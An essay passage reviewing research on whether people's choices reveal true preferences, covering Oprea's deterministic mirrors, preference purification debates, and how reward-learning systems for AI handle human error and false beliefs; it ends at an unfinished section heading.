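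The unresolved conflicts are hard to interpret. The last axiom in the table was the most popular, and few people can have wanted worse chances of winning, yet participants left almost half of their conflicts with that axiom unresolved. Perhaps they didn't see the problem. Tiredness also seems to have mattered. In a version where choosing for oneself cost $1, participants left 33 per cent of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity for a given axiom and 65 per cent at their last.

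Nielsen and Rehbeck then ran a shorter online study with 500 people, using only the axiom about mixing lotteries and its opposite. Participants changed their choices to fit the axiom in 31 per cent of conflicts, and to fit its opposite just as often. Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute this to noisier answers online, but if people revise their choices to fit an axiom no more often than its opposite, the revisions are poor evidence that the original choices were mistakes.

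A replication supports this doubt. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, found no evidence that people regard violations of four of the six axioms as mistakes. The four axioms are the two about combining lotteries, the one about better chances, and the one about repeated choices, which had the strongest support in the original study. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognise violations of the more demanding axioms even when someone points them out. If so, the fact that a person keeps her choice doesn't show that she meant it.

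In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) also confronted people with their initial choices, to separate preferences from mistakes. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) warns that such experiments involve some "education" or "preaching". Economists can't avoid this entirely, because explaining why a choice breaks a rule may also persuade someone that the rule matters.

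### Lotteries without the risk

Another way to test whether a choice is a mistake is to remove every legitimate reason for it and see whether people still make it. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, asked people to price sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 were empty. When the set was a lottery, the participant received the contents of one randomly drawn box. When it was a *deterministic mirror*, she received the average of all the boxes, which was $22.50 for certain. Someone who dislikes risk might reasonably pay less than $22.50 for the lottery, but the mirror has no risk, so she has no such reason to pay less for it. Calling a wrong price for the mirror a mistake requires only the normative assumption that people want more money.

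Oprea's 184 main participants made the same errors with mirrors that prospect theory describes for lotteries. They overpriced small chances of a gain and underpriced large ones, and did the reverse for losses. This pattern was on average 97 per cent as strong for mirrors as for lotteries, and apparent loss aversion was about 80 per cent as strong. People who made larger errors with mirrors also tended to price lotteries further from their average payout (correlation 0.62). Making the arithmetic easier had little effect. In a separate group of students with five times the incentives, the pattern was 82 per cent as strong for mirrors as for lotteries, and apparent loss aversion was 54 per cent as strong.

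Oprea concluded that these patterns are largely mistakes people make when something is hard to value, and that economists shouldn't treat them as tastes when judging welfare. This also assumes that people who make similar errors in both tasks make them for the same reason.

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in a comment with the same main title, *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, argued that the experiment had confused its participants. Three quarters of them had got at least one comprehension question about the instructions wrong. Among the rest, the typical participant priced mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

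Simonsohn explains on the blog Data Colada how careless answers could imitate prospect theory. Someone who picks a price at random between $0 and $25 will offer $12.50 on average. That is too much for a 10 per cent chance of $25, which is worth $2.50 on average, and too little for a 90 per cent chance, which is worth $22.50. If she is careless with both lotteries and mirrors, her errors on them will also be correlated. Data Colada reports that 21 per cent of Oprea's participants priced a clearly worse option above a better one, compared with about 3 per cent in earlier experiments.

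Oprea replied in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu* (2025) that the result for mirrors disappeared only because his critics had switched from means to medians. Even among people who answered every check correctly, mean prices for mirrors were wrong in the direction prospect theory predicts, and prices for mirrors and lotteries were still strongly correlated. He also argued that the checks were meant to teach people the rules, and that early wrong answers mostly showed a lack of effort.

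This is a good defence of the claim that people systematically misprice mirrors. But random answers would also push the mean in that direction, so the defence doesn't show that people in simpler experiments were making mistakes about lotteries. Oprea could say that hasty answers are the kind of mistake he means, but it would then matter how common they were in those experiments.

Wakker accepts that people can show the same patterns without risk, but denies that this refutes prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky based the theory on general features of perception, and never claimed that the patterns were rational or occurred only with risk. Oprea and Wakker disagree partly about the word "preference", which Oprea reserves for what matters to a person's welfare and Wakker uses for whatever the person chooses. Their views on welfare are closer than this disagreement suggests, since Wakker also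 wants to remove the patterns before giving advice.

### Three tests, three answers

Bernheim later joined Nielsen and others to compare ways of detecting bad choices. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between a sure amount and a chance of $30. Half the time the sure amount was $1 more than the gamble's average payout, and half the time it was $1 less. Someone who cared only about the average payout would take the sure amount half the time, but participants took it about three quarters of the time. The researchers used three tests to find out whether this caution was a mistake.

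The researchers first checked whether participants understood the options by asking them to fill in the chances and prizes. Those who answered correctly took the sure amount 75 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for those who made errors, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the caution. The researchers also asked participants how confident they were. When confidence was below 50 out of 100, participants took the sure amount only 43 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent otherwise. If low confidence is a sign of error, the risky choices were more likely to be mistakes than the cautious ones.

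The third test, like Oprea's, used choices without risk. Participants chose between two certain amounts, one of them written as a calculation, such as 0.5 × $30. They chose the other amount 64 per cent of the time, although it was larger only half the time. If the same error explains the caution seen in risky choices, that caution was a mistake.

Bernheim and colleagues found problems with all three tests. About a quarter of the people who chose the smaller amount in the riskless tasks had filled in the chances and prizes correctly, so the comprehension check missed their mistakes. People often reported low confidence because a gamble might turn out badly or because they liked both options about equally, and neither reason means they chose badly. When participants clearly understood that a task involved no risk, most of the resemblance between the two patterns disappeared, while their caution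 about real gambles remained. This removes one argument for calling that caution a mistake, but it doesn't show that they want to be cautious.

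## Is there a true preference behind inconsistent choices?

Calling a choice a mistake suggests that the person wanted something else. Economists who correct people's choices usually suppose that each person has a *latent preference*, a consistent ranking hidden by her errors. Recovering this ranking is called *preference purification*. Better experiments may identify errors more reliably, but they can't recover a ranking that doesn't exist, and a person may not have one for many everyday choices.

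### An agent inside a shell

In 1990, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave some students a coffee mug and asked at what prices they would sell it. They asked other students to choose between a mug and various sums of money. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money, but the median owner valued the mug at $7.12 and the median chooser at $3.12. Having just received a mug is a poor reason to value it twice as highly, but we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. Infante and colleagues raise the same question about workers who chose a free snack a week in advance. Among workers whose snacks would arrive at the same time of day, those who chose in the late afternoon, when people tend to be hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, than those who chose after lunch.

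Thaler and Sunstein answer such questions by asking what people would choose if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited mental ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues object that this treats a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. In this picture, the agent knows what it wants, but the shell gives it poor information, miscalculates and fails to carry out its decisions.

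No economist literally believes in the inner agent. Infante and colleagues argue that purification works only if each person could, by reasoning correctly, arrive at a ranking that doesn't depend on the frame, and that nobody has described the reasoning that would produce it. Kahneman had already complained that economists explain irrational choices psychologically and take rational ones for granted. Some psychologists divide the mind into a fast, automatic system and a slow, reflective one. On their account, the slow system evolved later and mostly helps when the fast one runs into difficulty, so there is little reason to expect it to produce a full set of preferences by itself, as it would have to if it were the inner agent.

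Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. For example, energy companies sell the same electricity under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. This is a mistake because everyone would rather pay less for the same electricity. Anyone with a calculator can work out which tariff costs least, but no such calculation can show how much a mug is worth to someone.

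### SuperReasoner goes to lunch

Infante and colleagues test the idea of a latent preference by imagining SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, and who knows every published fact. Joe's own choices depend on which food is displayed more prominently. On Thaler and Sunstein's account, SuperReasoner's choices reveal what Joe really prefers, so they must not depend on the display.

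SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. He could instantly apply a correct formula for combining health and enjoyment into one score, but we have no reason to think that Joe's values contain one, and greater intelligence wouldn't create it. Without such a formula, SuperReasoner may be unable to determine which food is better for him overall. He still feels Joe's inclination towards whichever food is at the front of the display. If he acts on it, he hasn't miscalculated, overlooked anything or lost control of himself, so his choice can depend on the display, as Joe's does, without being an error.

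SuperReasoner doesn't have to believe that cake gets better when someone moves it forward. Daniel Hausman defines a preference as a judgement that takes everything relevant into account, and the position of the cake isn't relevant. SuperReasoner can accept that definition and say he has no preference between the two foods, only an inclination.

If a fully rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to complete his ranking, if necessary by picking an order arbitrarily. The cafeteria director could not find out which order he would pick, and it is hard to see why an order invented by an imaginary reasoner should count as Joe's own preference.

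Leonard Savage, whose axioms require a complete ranking, once filled such a gap himself. The economist Maurice Allais had asked him to choose between two pairs of gambles, which Savage later rewrote as a lottery with 100 tickets:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, safer | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| First pair, riskier | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
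| Second pair, safer | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Second pair, riskier | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Like many people, Savage preferred the safer gamble in the first pair and the riskier one in the second. Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble he takes, so under his axioms only the first eleven tickets matter, and on those the two pairs are identical. He then asked himself whether he would rather have $500,000 for certain or ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He preferred the certain sum, switched to the safer gamble in the second pair, and felt that he had "corrected an error".

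Infante and colleagues reply that he had only added a third question and decided to trust his answer to it. He could have been just as consistent by keeping the riskier gamble in the second pair and switching to it in the first. His willingness to accept the preference he arrived at doesn't show that he had it all along.

### Joe in front of the mirror

Hausman replied that we can sometimes tell what someone prefers from ordinary facts about him, without imagining an inner agent. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman concluded that health and appearance matter more to Joe than the pleasure of sweets, and that he would therefore prefer the fruit if he weren't subject to lapses.

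*‘On the Econ within’* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) responds by adding detail to the story. In its version, Joe cares about his health, but he also values life's small pleasures and thinks people can be too rigid about their resolutions. In front of the mirror, not hungry and looking at his waistline, he regrets the cake. At the counter, he weighs the same things and chooses the cake. If he had been short of money and had to settle for the cheaper fruit, he might have regretted that instead. To call the cake a mistake, Hausman has to assume that Joe weighs things correctly at the mirror and incorrectly at the counter. Asking Joe which of the two is his true self may not help, because his answer could also depend on where he is when asked.

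The rejoinder is strong against this version of Joe, but some people's regrets are more one-sided. If Joe regretted the cake every time and never regretted the fruit, most of his friends would conclude that he wanted to eat fruit. They would be relying on the normative assumption that a person is a better judge of his own life after lunch than during it. That is often reasonable, but someone who is no longer hungry may underrate what the cake was worth to him.

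Hausman later came to agree with part of the criticism. In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (2022), he accepts that Thaler and Sunstein's position does commit them to an inner rational agent, and proposes a standard that doesn't need one. Mary, a borderline diabetic, takes a second helping of chocolate mousse on Tuesday evening and regrets it on Wednesday morning. Hausman calls the second helping a mistake because so much sugar is usually harmful to people like her, whichever of her two attitudes is more authentic. He thinks such rules of thumb justify putting the fruit at the front of a counter, since anyone who wants the mousse can still take it. This is a sensible defence of gentle policies, but it gives up Thaler and Sunstein's claim to judge people's welfare purely by their own standards.

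### The nearest coherent person

Lukas Beck tried to defend purification in 2023 by defining purified preferences without reference to any inner process. He distinguished two ideas of rationality. People are *procedurally* rational if they reach their attitudes by reasoning correctly, and *structurally* rational if their attitudes fit together, however they came by them. A woman's attitudes don't fit together if, for example, she intends to stay healthy, believes she must choose fruit to do so, knows the choice is up to her, and still intends to take cake. In Beck's view, her purified preferences are those she would have if her attitudes fit together and were otherwise as close as possible to her real ones.

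This definition avoids assuming an inner agent, because it describes how her attitudes should relate to one another, not how her mind works. Fumagalli (2025) similarly argues in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* that economists can check whether a preference is well informed and consistent without knowing what mental process produced it.

But several coherent versions of a person may be equally close to her. The woman at the counter could resolve her conflict either by deciding to take the fruit or by giving up her intention to stay healthy, and these changes lead to different lunches. Beck replies that giving up on health would probably clash with many of her other attitudes, but he grants that real ties can be frequent. He would break them with general evidence about what is good for people, such as the fact that health usually is. This requires him to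 treat preferences as evidence of a person's welfare, not as what her welfare consists in. His solution is workable, but when there is a tie, what she "really" prefers depends on a general view of what is good for people.

### Three flats and no answer

Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, argues that such ties are often unavoidable in principle. She grants that people ought to have complete and transitive preferences, and asks whether it follows that economists can measure their welfare precisely. Her example is someone looking for a flat:

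| Flat | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | small | medium | close |
| D | medium | short | far |
| E | large | long | medium distance |

Suppose someone choosing between three flats, C, D and E, compares two at a time and prefers the one with more advantages. D beats C on size and commute, E beats D on size and nature, and C beats E on commute and nature. Her preferences go in a circle, so an estate agent could charge her a fee each time she changes her mind. This gives her a good reason to become consistent, which she can do by reversing any one of the three comparisons. Ranking C above D puts C first, ranking D above E puts D first, and ranking E above C puts E first. Consistency alone doesn't determine which of these she should choose. Her own wishes may not determine it either, because she has never settled how much commuting a larger flat is worth.

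Thoma's *precision fallacy* is to infer that because this woman ought to have precise preferences, there is already a precise fact about which flat is best for her. Calling all the flats equally good doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose D's building has flats of many sizes, and she clearly prefers the largest to C. If she were exactly indifferent between C and D, any flat in the building slightly larger than D would be better than C. More probably, there is a range of sizes for which nothing about her determines how the flat compares with C.

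Vague wishes cause similar trouble even when only one thing matters. Suppose all she wants is a tasteful flat, and she views a long row of flats, from tacky to tasteful, each differing from the next by something as small as a golden door handle. No single handle makes a tacky flat tasteful, so she is indifferent between neighbours, yet she clearly prefers the last flat to the first. To be consistent, she would have to draw a line between two flats that seem equally tasteful to her.

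If she makes up her mind by refining what she wants, there may then be a fact about which flat is best for her. But if she simply picks a ranking to stop going in circles, Thoma thinks one can still argue that there is no such fact.

This argument applies to Beck's definition as well as to the inner agent, since it concerns the preferences a person would have if she were rational. More data wouldn't help, because there is no fact to find. Thoma also warns that an economist whose method must give one answer will have to supply part of it himself, perhaps without noticing, for instance by assuming that people really prefer the healthier snack. He may then "correct" people who were not acting against their own interests. Thoma doesn't measure how often people lack a settled preference, and some who hesitate between flats may have one that they haven't yet worked out.

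### Rankings with gaps

Much of welfare economics survives these criticisms. If one flat is larger, cheaper and closer to work than another, and they are otherwise alike, it is better for the woman however her preferences are made consistent. Thoma therefore recommends criteria that allow incomplete rankings, such as Bernheim and Rangel's, or an openly objective account of welfare, like Hausman's rules of thumb. She would want an objective account to be subject to democratic control.

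A gap in a person's ranking may mean that she has no preference, or only that nobody has discovered her mistake. Abrahamson (2024), in *Permissible preference purification*, argues that economists should look for the source of each inconsistency before deciding whether to correct it. The director can reasonably discount Joe's choice of cake if he chose it because it hid the fruit, but has nothing to correct if Joe has seen both and is undecided.

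Professionals sometimes need a single answer even when a person's preferences are inconsistent. A doctor treating an unconscious patient may have only the patient's inconsistent replies to an old survey. Infante and colleagues would let her adjust the replies to fit her method of making decisions. They call this *regularisation* and compare it to mapping unemployment, where an economist may have to assign one address to a job seeker with two homes. The doctor's calculation may be useful, but she shouldn't claim to have discovered what the patient really wanted.

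### Valuing opportunity

Robert Sugden, one of the three critics, proposed an *opportunity criterion* in 2004, based on what people are free to choose instead of how well their preferences are satisfied. If one menu contains everything on another and something more, it gives a person at least as much opportunity, whatever she would pick from either. If the cafeteria adds pears, Joe has more opportunity even if he would take a pear only when it was at the front. Sugden used the criterion to defend competitive markets without assuming that the people trading in them have consistent preferences.

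Infante and colleagues note that welfare economists usually advise an imaginary planner who wants to do people good. Sugden would rather advise citizens, who employ public officials to act for them. Citizens may know that their choices depend on context and still want officials to respect those choices. His ideal citizen treats her past and future choices as her own, including the ones she regrets.

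The criterion gives no guidance in several cases where someone needs advice. Both arrangements of the counter offer Joe the same food, so the director can't use it to choose between them. It doesn't help the doctor either, because an unconscious patient can't choose anything. It also can't compare two menus by inclusion when each has something the other lacks.

A longer menu can also make someone worse off. Kőszegi and Rabin's shopper was bothered by having candy within reach, and Bernheim and Rangel's shopper bought no jam when there were thirty kinds. Sugden can reply that he is measuring opportunity, not welfare, but people care about both. Hausman sees no need to give up on well-being just because the inner agent doesn't exist. A friend of Mary's who valued only her opportunities would have no reason to worry about her second helping of mousse.

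### When asking creates the answer

Many psychologists conclude that people often *construct* their preferences when asked for them, using whatever the question brings to mind. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that many people choose a gamble with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second gamble. Choosing and pricing seem to involve different mental processes, and Infante and colleagues point out that neither method is obviously biased.

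People don't construct their preferences from nothing. Hausman describes Maryanne, a vegetarian for many years, who is very unlikely to order a steak. But when she chooses among unfamiliar vegetarian dishes in a Chinese restaurant, she may make up her ranking as she reads the menu, and she might have ranked the dishes differently in other company or if the menu had been in another typeface. An observer can learn from her orders that she is committed to vegetarianism, but her choice of one dish over another may reveal little about what she wanted before she sat down.

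Asking someone what she prefers can change her preference. The effect can last, because people often come to value the option they chose more and the one they rejected less, especially when their original preference was weak. If a researcher asks again a week later and gets the same answer, he may be measuring the effect of his first question. For the same reason, satisfaction with an option is doubtful evidence of a prior preference for it. Hausman observes that employees who join a pension plan by default may be content with it, and might have been equally content outside it if the default had been different.

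A constructed preference can still deserve respect. As Fumagalli notes, Bernheim accepts that people often combine the many aspects of their experience only when they have to choose, and he still bases welfare on their choices. Someone who decides in a restaurant that she wants the aubergine then wants it, and the waiter should bring it. But the economist can't assume that a different question would have produced the same preference.

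In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) apply this view to AI systems that people use for months or years. They object that most research on making AI serve human preferences treats those preferences as fixed. In their model, a person has short-term wants, practical goals, longer commitments tied to her identity, and broad values. All of these can change, and an AI system's actions affect both the world and her preferences. Its designers therefore have to govern both how it influences her preferences and how well it satisfies them. Kanwal and Tran want changes in her preferences to be coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and acceptable to her on reflection, and to leave her more able to direct her own life.

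These are reasonable aims, but a person's approval on reflection is weaker evidence than it looks. Kanwal and Tran mention that a weekend of YouTube recommendations can turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan. She may sincerely approve of her new taste, but other recommendations might have made her a fan of a different band, and she might have approved of that just as sincerely. Her approval therefore doesn't show that the recommendations she got were better for her than the others.

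## How do reward-learning systems handle human error and false belief?

Programmers who build reward-learning systems usually assume that a person has settled preferences and that her choices depart from them only at random. But she may have no settled preference between, say, two flats. Treating errors as random works well for occasional slips, but it fails when she keeps making the same mistake or acts on a false belief. Recent experiments show that people's feedback to machines depends on what they believe, and every method for correcting this relies on further assumptions about the people giving the feedback.

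### Slips and habits

The formula that Christiano and colleagues used for pairs of clips is a special case of Boltzmann rationality. With any number of options, a person picks option a with probability

P(a) = exp(β·V(a)) / Σ exp(β·V(b)),

where the sum runs over every option b, V is how much she values an option, and β is how reliably she picks the better one. When there are only two options, an observer can turn the formula round and read her values from how often she chooses each:

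V(a) − V(b) = ln(times she chose a ÷ times she chose b) ÷ β.

Suppose β is 1 and a woman always wants tea from a machine but hits the coffee button by accident one time in ten. The observer sees nine teas for every coffee and infers that she values tea more by ln 9, or about 2.2. The slips affect his estimate of how strongly she prefers tea, but he is right that she prefers it.

Now suppose she wants salad for lunch, but she passes a doughnut shop on the way to the salad bar and gives in two days out of three. The formula implies that she values doughnuts more by ln 2, or about 0.7. Each doughnut doubles the odds of this hypothesis against the opposite one, that she values salad more by the same amount, and each salad halves them. An observer who starts with even odds will, after 20 doughnuts and 10 salads, think the wrong hypothesis 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as the right one. More data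 makes him surer of his mistake, because the formula cannot represent lapses that tend to go in one direction.

Developers of leading language models now combine several kinds of training, and only some of them infer values from behaviour. A model first learns by imitation, predicting human text and copying good examples. Fitting a reward model to raters' comparisons does infer values from their behaviour, usually with the Boltzmann formula. In constitutional training, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model evaluates answers against written principles, so it has to interpret people's words instead of their choices. For mathematics and programming, developers can often reward a model automatically when its answer is correct or its program passes a set of tests.

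### Alice, Beth and the doughnut shop

One way to handle systematic errors is to include them in the model of how a person plans. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, a form of present bias in which a reward d steps away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. If k is 1 and each step is a day, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to them now. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because these are worth $3.44 and $3.23 to them now.

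Their imaginary agents walk around a small grid looking for lunch. Alice sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. This could happen if a doughnut gives her 10 units of pleasure at once and takes away 8 a step later, while the café gives her 2 at once and 4 a step later. The café is better for her overall, by 6 to 2. Ten steps from the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 10/11 − 8/12, or 0.24, and the café, three steps further on, is worth 2/14 + 4/15, or 0.41, so she heads for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 6 and the café only 1.3. Alice is *naive*, meaning she didn't foresee this change. Beth has similar tastes but is *sophisticated*. She knows what would happen at the door, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

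Evans and colleagues' program infers an agent's tastes, beliefs, discounting and noise together from the agent's route. It calculates how likely each of many combinations would be to produce that route, then updates their probabilities. From Alice's route, it infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive and prefers the café, but not by enough to resist a doughnut once she is at the doughnut shop's door. If Beth's detour passes a closed noodle shop, another possible explanation is that she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was shut.

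In one case, an agent goes to the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The program gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café. The same kind of program without hyperbolic discounting infers that the agent prefers doughnuts and has to treat the café trip as noise.

The agents were imaginary and had no true preferences to check the program's inferences against, so Evans and colleagues asked people to interpret the same routes. In one experiment, 120 people who already had evidence that the agent liked the café rated temptation as the best explanation. In another, 71 people without that background wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the program's three highest-scoring explanations matched theirs. Finally, 50 people saw the three trips, and 54 per cent thought the agent preferred the café, with a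 margin of error of seven points, which is close to the program's 0.59 but also to an even split.

The results suggest that the program interprets behaviour roughly as people do. But people could be wrong in the same way, and Evans and colleagues wanted a better standard than human judgement. The program also depends on two normative assumptions. Its programmers chose which errors an agent could make, and they treated her undiscounted tastes as what she really values. If she makes a kind of error they didn't include, the program has to treat it as noise or as a taste.

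### Learning the planner from data

Nobody can list every human error, so Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn how people plan, biases included, rather than assume particular biases. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), they trained a neural network planner that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy, and tested it on simulated agents with biases such as hyperbolic discounting and overconfidence.

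Any reward function can fit any behaviour if the planner can be anything, so "On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" (Shah et al., 2019) assumes that an agent plans in the same way across similar tasks. One version of its method also assumes that the agent's rewards are known in some tasks, which makes it possible to identify her errors there and look for the same errors elsewhere. The other version assumes that she is close to optimal. It first trains a neural network to plan well, then adjusts this planner and the rewards together. Starting from a good planner makes it less likely that the search will end with one that pursues the opposite of every goal.

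Shah and colleagues found that learning the planner gave better estimates of the agents' rewards than assuming the wrong planner. But the neural network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this inaccuracy worsened the estimates more than learning the bias improved them. They recommended a compromise between learning everything from data and using what psychologists already know about human biases.

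### How wrong can the model be?

Any model of human error will be slightly wrong, so it matters how much small errors in the model affect the inferred reward function. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, ask how far an inferred reward function can be from the true one when the observer's model of behaviour is nearly right. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders.

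If the observer has the wrong value for β, he misjudges how strongly the person prefers one thing to another, but he still ranks her policies correctly. In the tea example, doubling β halves the estimated gap between tea and coffee but leaves tea ahead.

An observer's errors about how much a person values the future can do much more damage. Suppose a woman can make an effort today, with a disutility of 89.5 units, for a benefit of 100 tomorrow. Her discount factor is 0.90, so the benefit is worth 90 to her today. Her net gain is 0.5, so she makes the effort slightly more often than not. An observer who thinks her discount factor is 0.91 values the benefit at 91. He correctly infers the gain of 0.5 from how often she makes the effort, and so concludes that the disutility is 90.5. If a helper later combines this estimate with her real discount factor, it calculates a loss of 0.5 and advises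 her against the effort.

Skalse and Abate prove that for a wide class of models, including optimal and Boltzmann-rational ones, any error in the discount factor or about what actions lead to, however small, can put the inferred reward function at a distance of at least 0.5 from the true one. Small errors in the observed policy can bring the distance arbitrarily close to 1. For instance, someone who values tea 0.01 more than coffee chooses tea 50.25 per cent of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses tea 49.75 per cent of the time. An observer who miscounts by half a percentage point can confuse the two.

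These theorems concern the worst case and don't show how often it arises. In the tea example, the confusion hardly matters to the drinker, because she barely cares which she gets. Skalse and Abate's measure doesn't depend on the size of the stakes, so the confusion gets the largest possible error score. They note that an observer could avoid some bad cases by considering only certain reward functions, provided the true one is among them. Still, a designer can't assume that a nearly correct model of people will yield nearly correct values.

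### Elfie on the ice

The theorem about what actions lead to applies directly to false beliefs, because someone with a false belief plans for a world that differs from the real one. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) tested whether such beliefs also affect the feedback people give to a machine. They asked 211 people, mostly students, to help plan a route for an elf who wanted to reach a cookie without falling off a cliff.

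Each participant saw either dry grass or ice, chosen at random. The researchers then told them, also at random, that the ground was either stable or so slippery that Elfie might slide off the edge. The goal stayed the same throughout. Participants never saw Elfie move, so they couldn't learn which description was true. They rated how likely she was to slip on a path near the edge, then gave feedback by choosing between two routes, dragging points on a route to correct it, and placing obstacles to interrupt a plan.

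People who read that the ground was slippery gave feedback that favoured longer, safer routes. The difference between the two groups was about one standard deviation on both grass and ice. A system that assumed everyone understood the ground correctly might conclude that some people simply like Elfie to take long walks. Asking for corrections instead of comparisons wouldn't solve this, because the researchers found no clear difference between the three kinds of feedback.

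Shaheen and colleagues also estimated that participants' beliefs about slipping accounted for about 0.6 of a standard deviation of the difference on grass and 0.3 on ice. The rest may reflect beliefs that a single rating didn't capture, or a wish to do what the experimenters seemed to want. The descriptions were also more extreme than most real misunderstandings. But the experiment supports the main point that two people with the same goal can give a machine systematically different feedback.

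### What raters think the learner can do

Raters may also have false beliefs about the machine. Someone comparing two videos of a self-driving car might prefer a fast route near a cliff if she thinks the car drives perfectly, but a slow route inland if she thinks it might swerve. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, showed one group of participants a video of a simulated car driving well, a second group a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third group no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one.

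People who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed clearly from the people who had seen no video. The evidence is also limited because, of the 259 people recruited, only 46 remained in each group after attention checks and some random removals to make the groups equal, and the researchers counted only answers given with extreme confidence.

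Dandekar and colleagues argue that raters should have in mind the best policy the machine could actually learn from their feedback, which may be far from perfect. In a simulation, they trained an agent that sometimes moved at random, using artificial raters with different beliefs about how often it did so. Accurate beliefs usually helped, but not always. When the agent moved at random half the time, it scored an average of −7.36 with raters who knew this and −8.45 with raters who expected it to be perfect. But when it moved at random only a tenth of the time, it scored 1.47 with raters who knew this and 3.11 with raters who expected perfection.

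### Training people to fit the formula

Instead of improving the model of the rater, researchers can change how she answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) considered two main models of what people judge when they compare clips. Under the usual model, people add up the rewards in each clip. Under the other, they judge how far the decisions in the clip fall short of the best ones available. A clip of someone winning the lottery scores well on the first measure and badly on the second, because buying the ticket was a poor decision.

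Participants learned the rules of a delivery game, including the points for each event, and then compared routes. The researchers tried several ways of getting them to use one measure or the other:

| What the researchers changed | Aiming for total reward | Aiming for quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant score beside each route (about 40 people per group) | closer to the model | closer to the model |
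| Taught people to calculate the score (10 per group) | closer to the model | closer to the model |
| Taught it in one game, then asked about another (10 per group) | closer to the model | no clear change |
| Reworded the question (9 per group) | slightly closer | too small to distinguish from chance |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?". Most of the changes also led to better reward functions, but training people to add up rewards led to worse ones than no training, even though the trained people followed the formula closely. The researchers attribute this to the total-reward model, which can leave the reward function poorly determined even when people follow the model.

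The researchers stress that they aimed to change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. This distinction is easy to maintain in the delivery game, because the researchers had assigned the points. It would be harder with raters judging, for example, whether an answer is kind. People often form a preference while answering a question about it, so teaching them a method of comparison might also change what they want.

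### Show or tell

A person who wants an AI agent to act for her can describe her preferences or show it her past choices. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two methods in an experiment with 267 people in the United States. Each participant made 13 choices between lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose between similar lotteries for her. She later made 13 new choices, and Ellis and Huang checked how many of them the AI predicted correctly. They used Claude Opus 4.5, a leading language model at the time.

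The AI correctly predicted 74 per cent of a person's new choices when given her earlier choices, 71 per cent when given her instructions, and 65 per cent when given no information about her. Just two suitably difficult earlier choices were as useful as her instructions. The difference in accuracy between using choices and using instructions was larger for people who more often broke the rules of expected utility, as Savage did with Allais's gambles. Perhaps their preferences were harder to put into words.

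Individual results varied widely around the averages. Past choices worked better for 46 per cent of participants, instructions worked better for 28 per cent, and the two worked equally well for the rest. Participants also had to decide which kind of information the AI should use. Among those for whom it made a difference, 56 per cent chose the better kind, which is not clearly better than guessing.

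Ellis and Huang scored the AI by how well it predicted what participants chose next, so their results don't establish that choices reveal what people want better than words do. An AI that copied a person's regular mistakes would score well. Suppose a participant writes that she wants the highest average payout, then miscalculates it in the same way in both rounds. An AI that followed her instructions would choose the lottery she was looking for and lose marks because she chose a different one. Ellis and Huang suggest studying cases such as present bias, where words and choices may diverge and it is unclear which to trust.

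### Ten items, and two ways to get there

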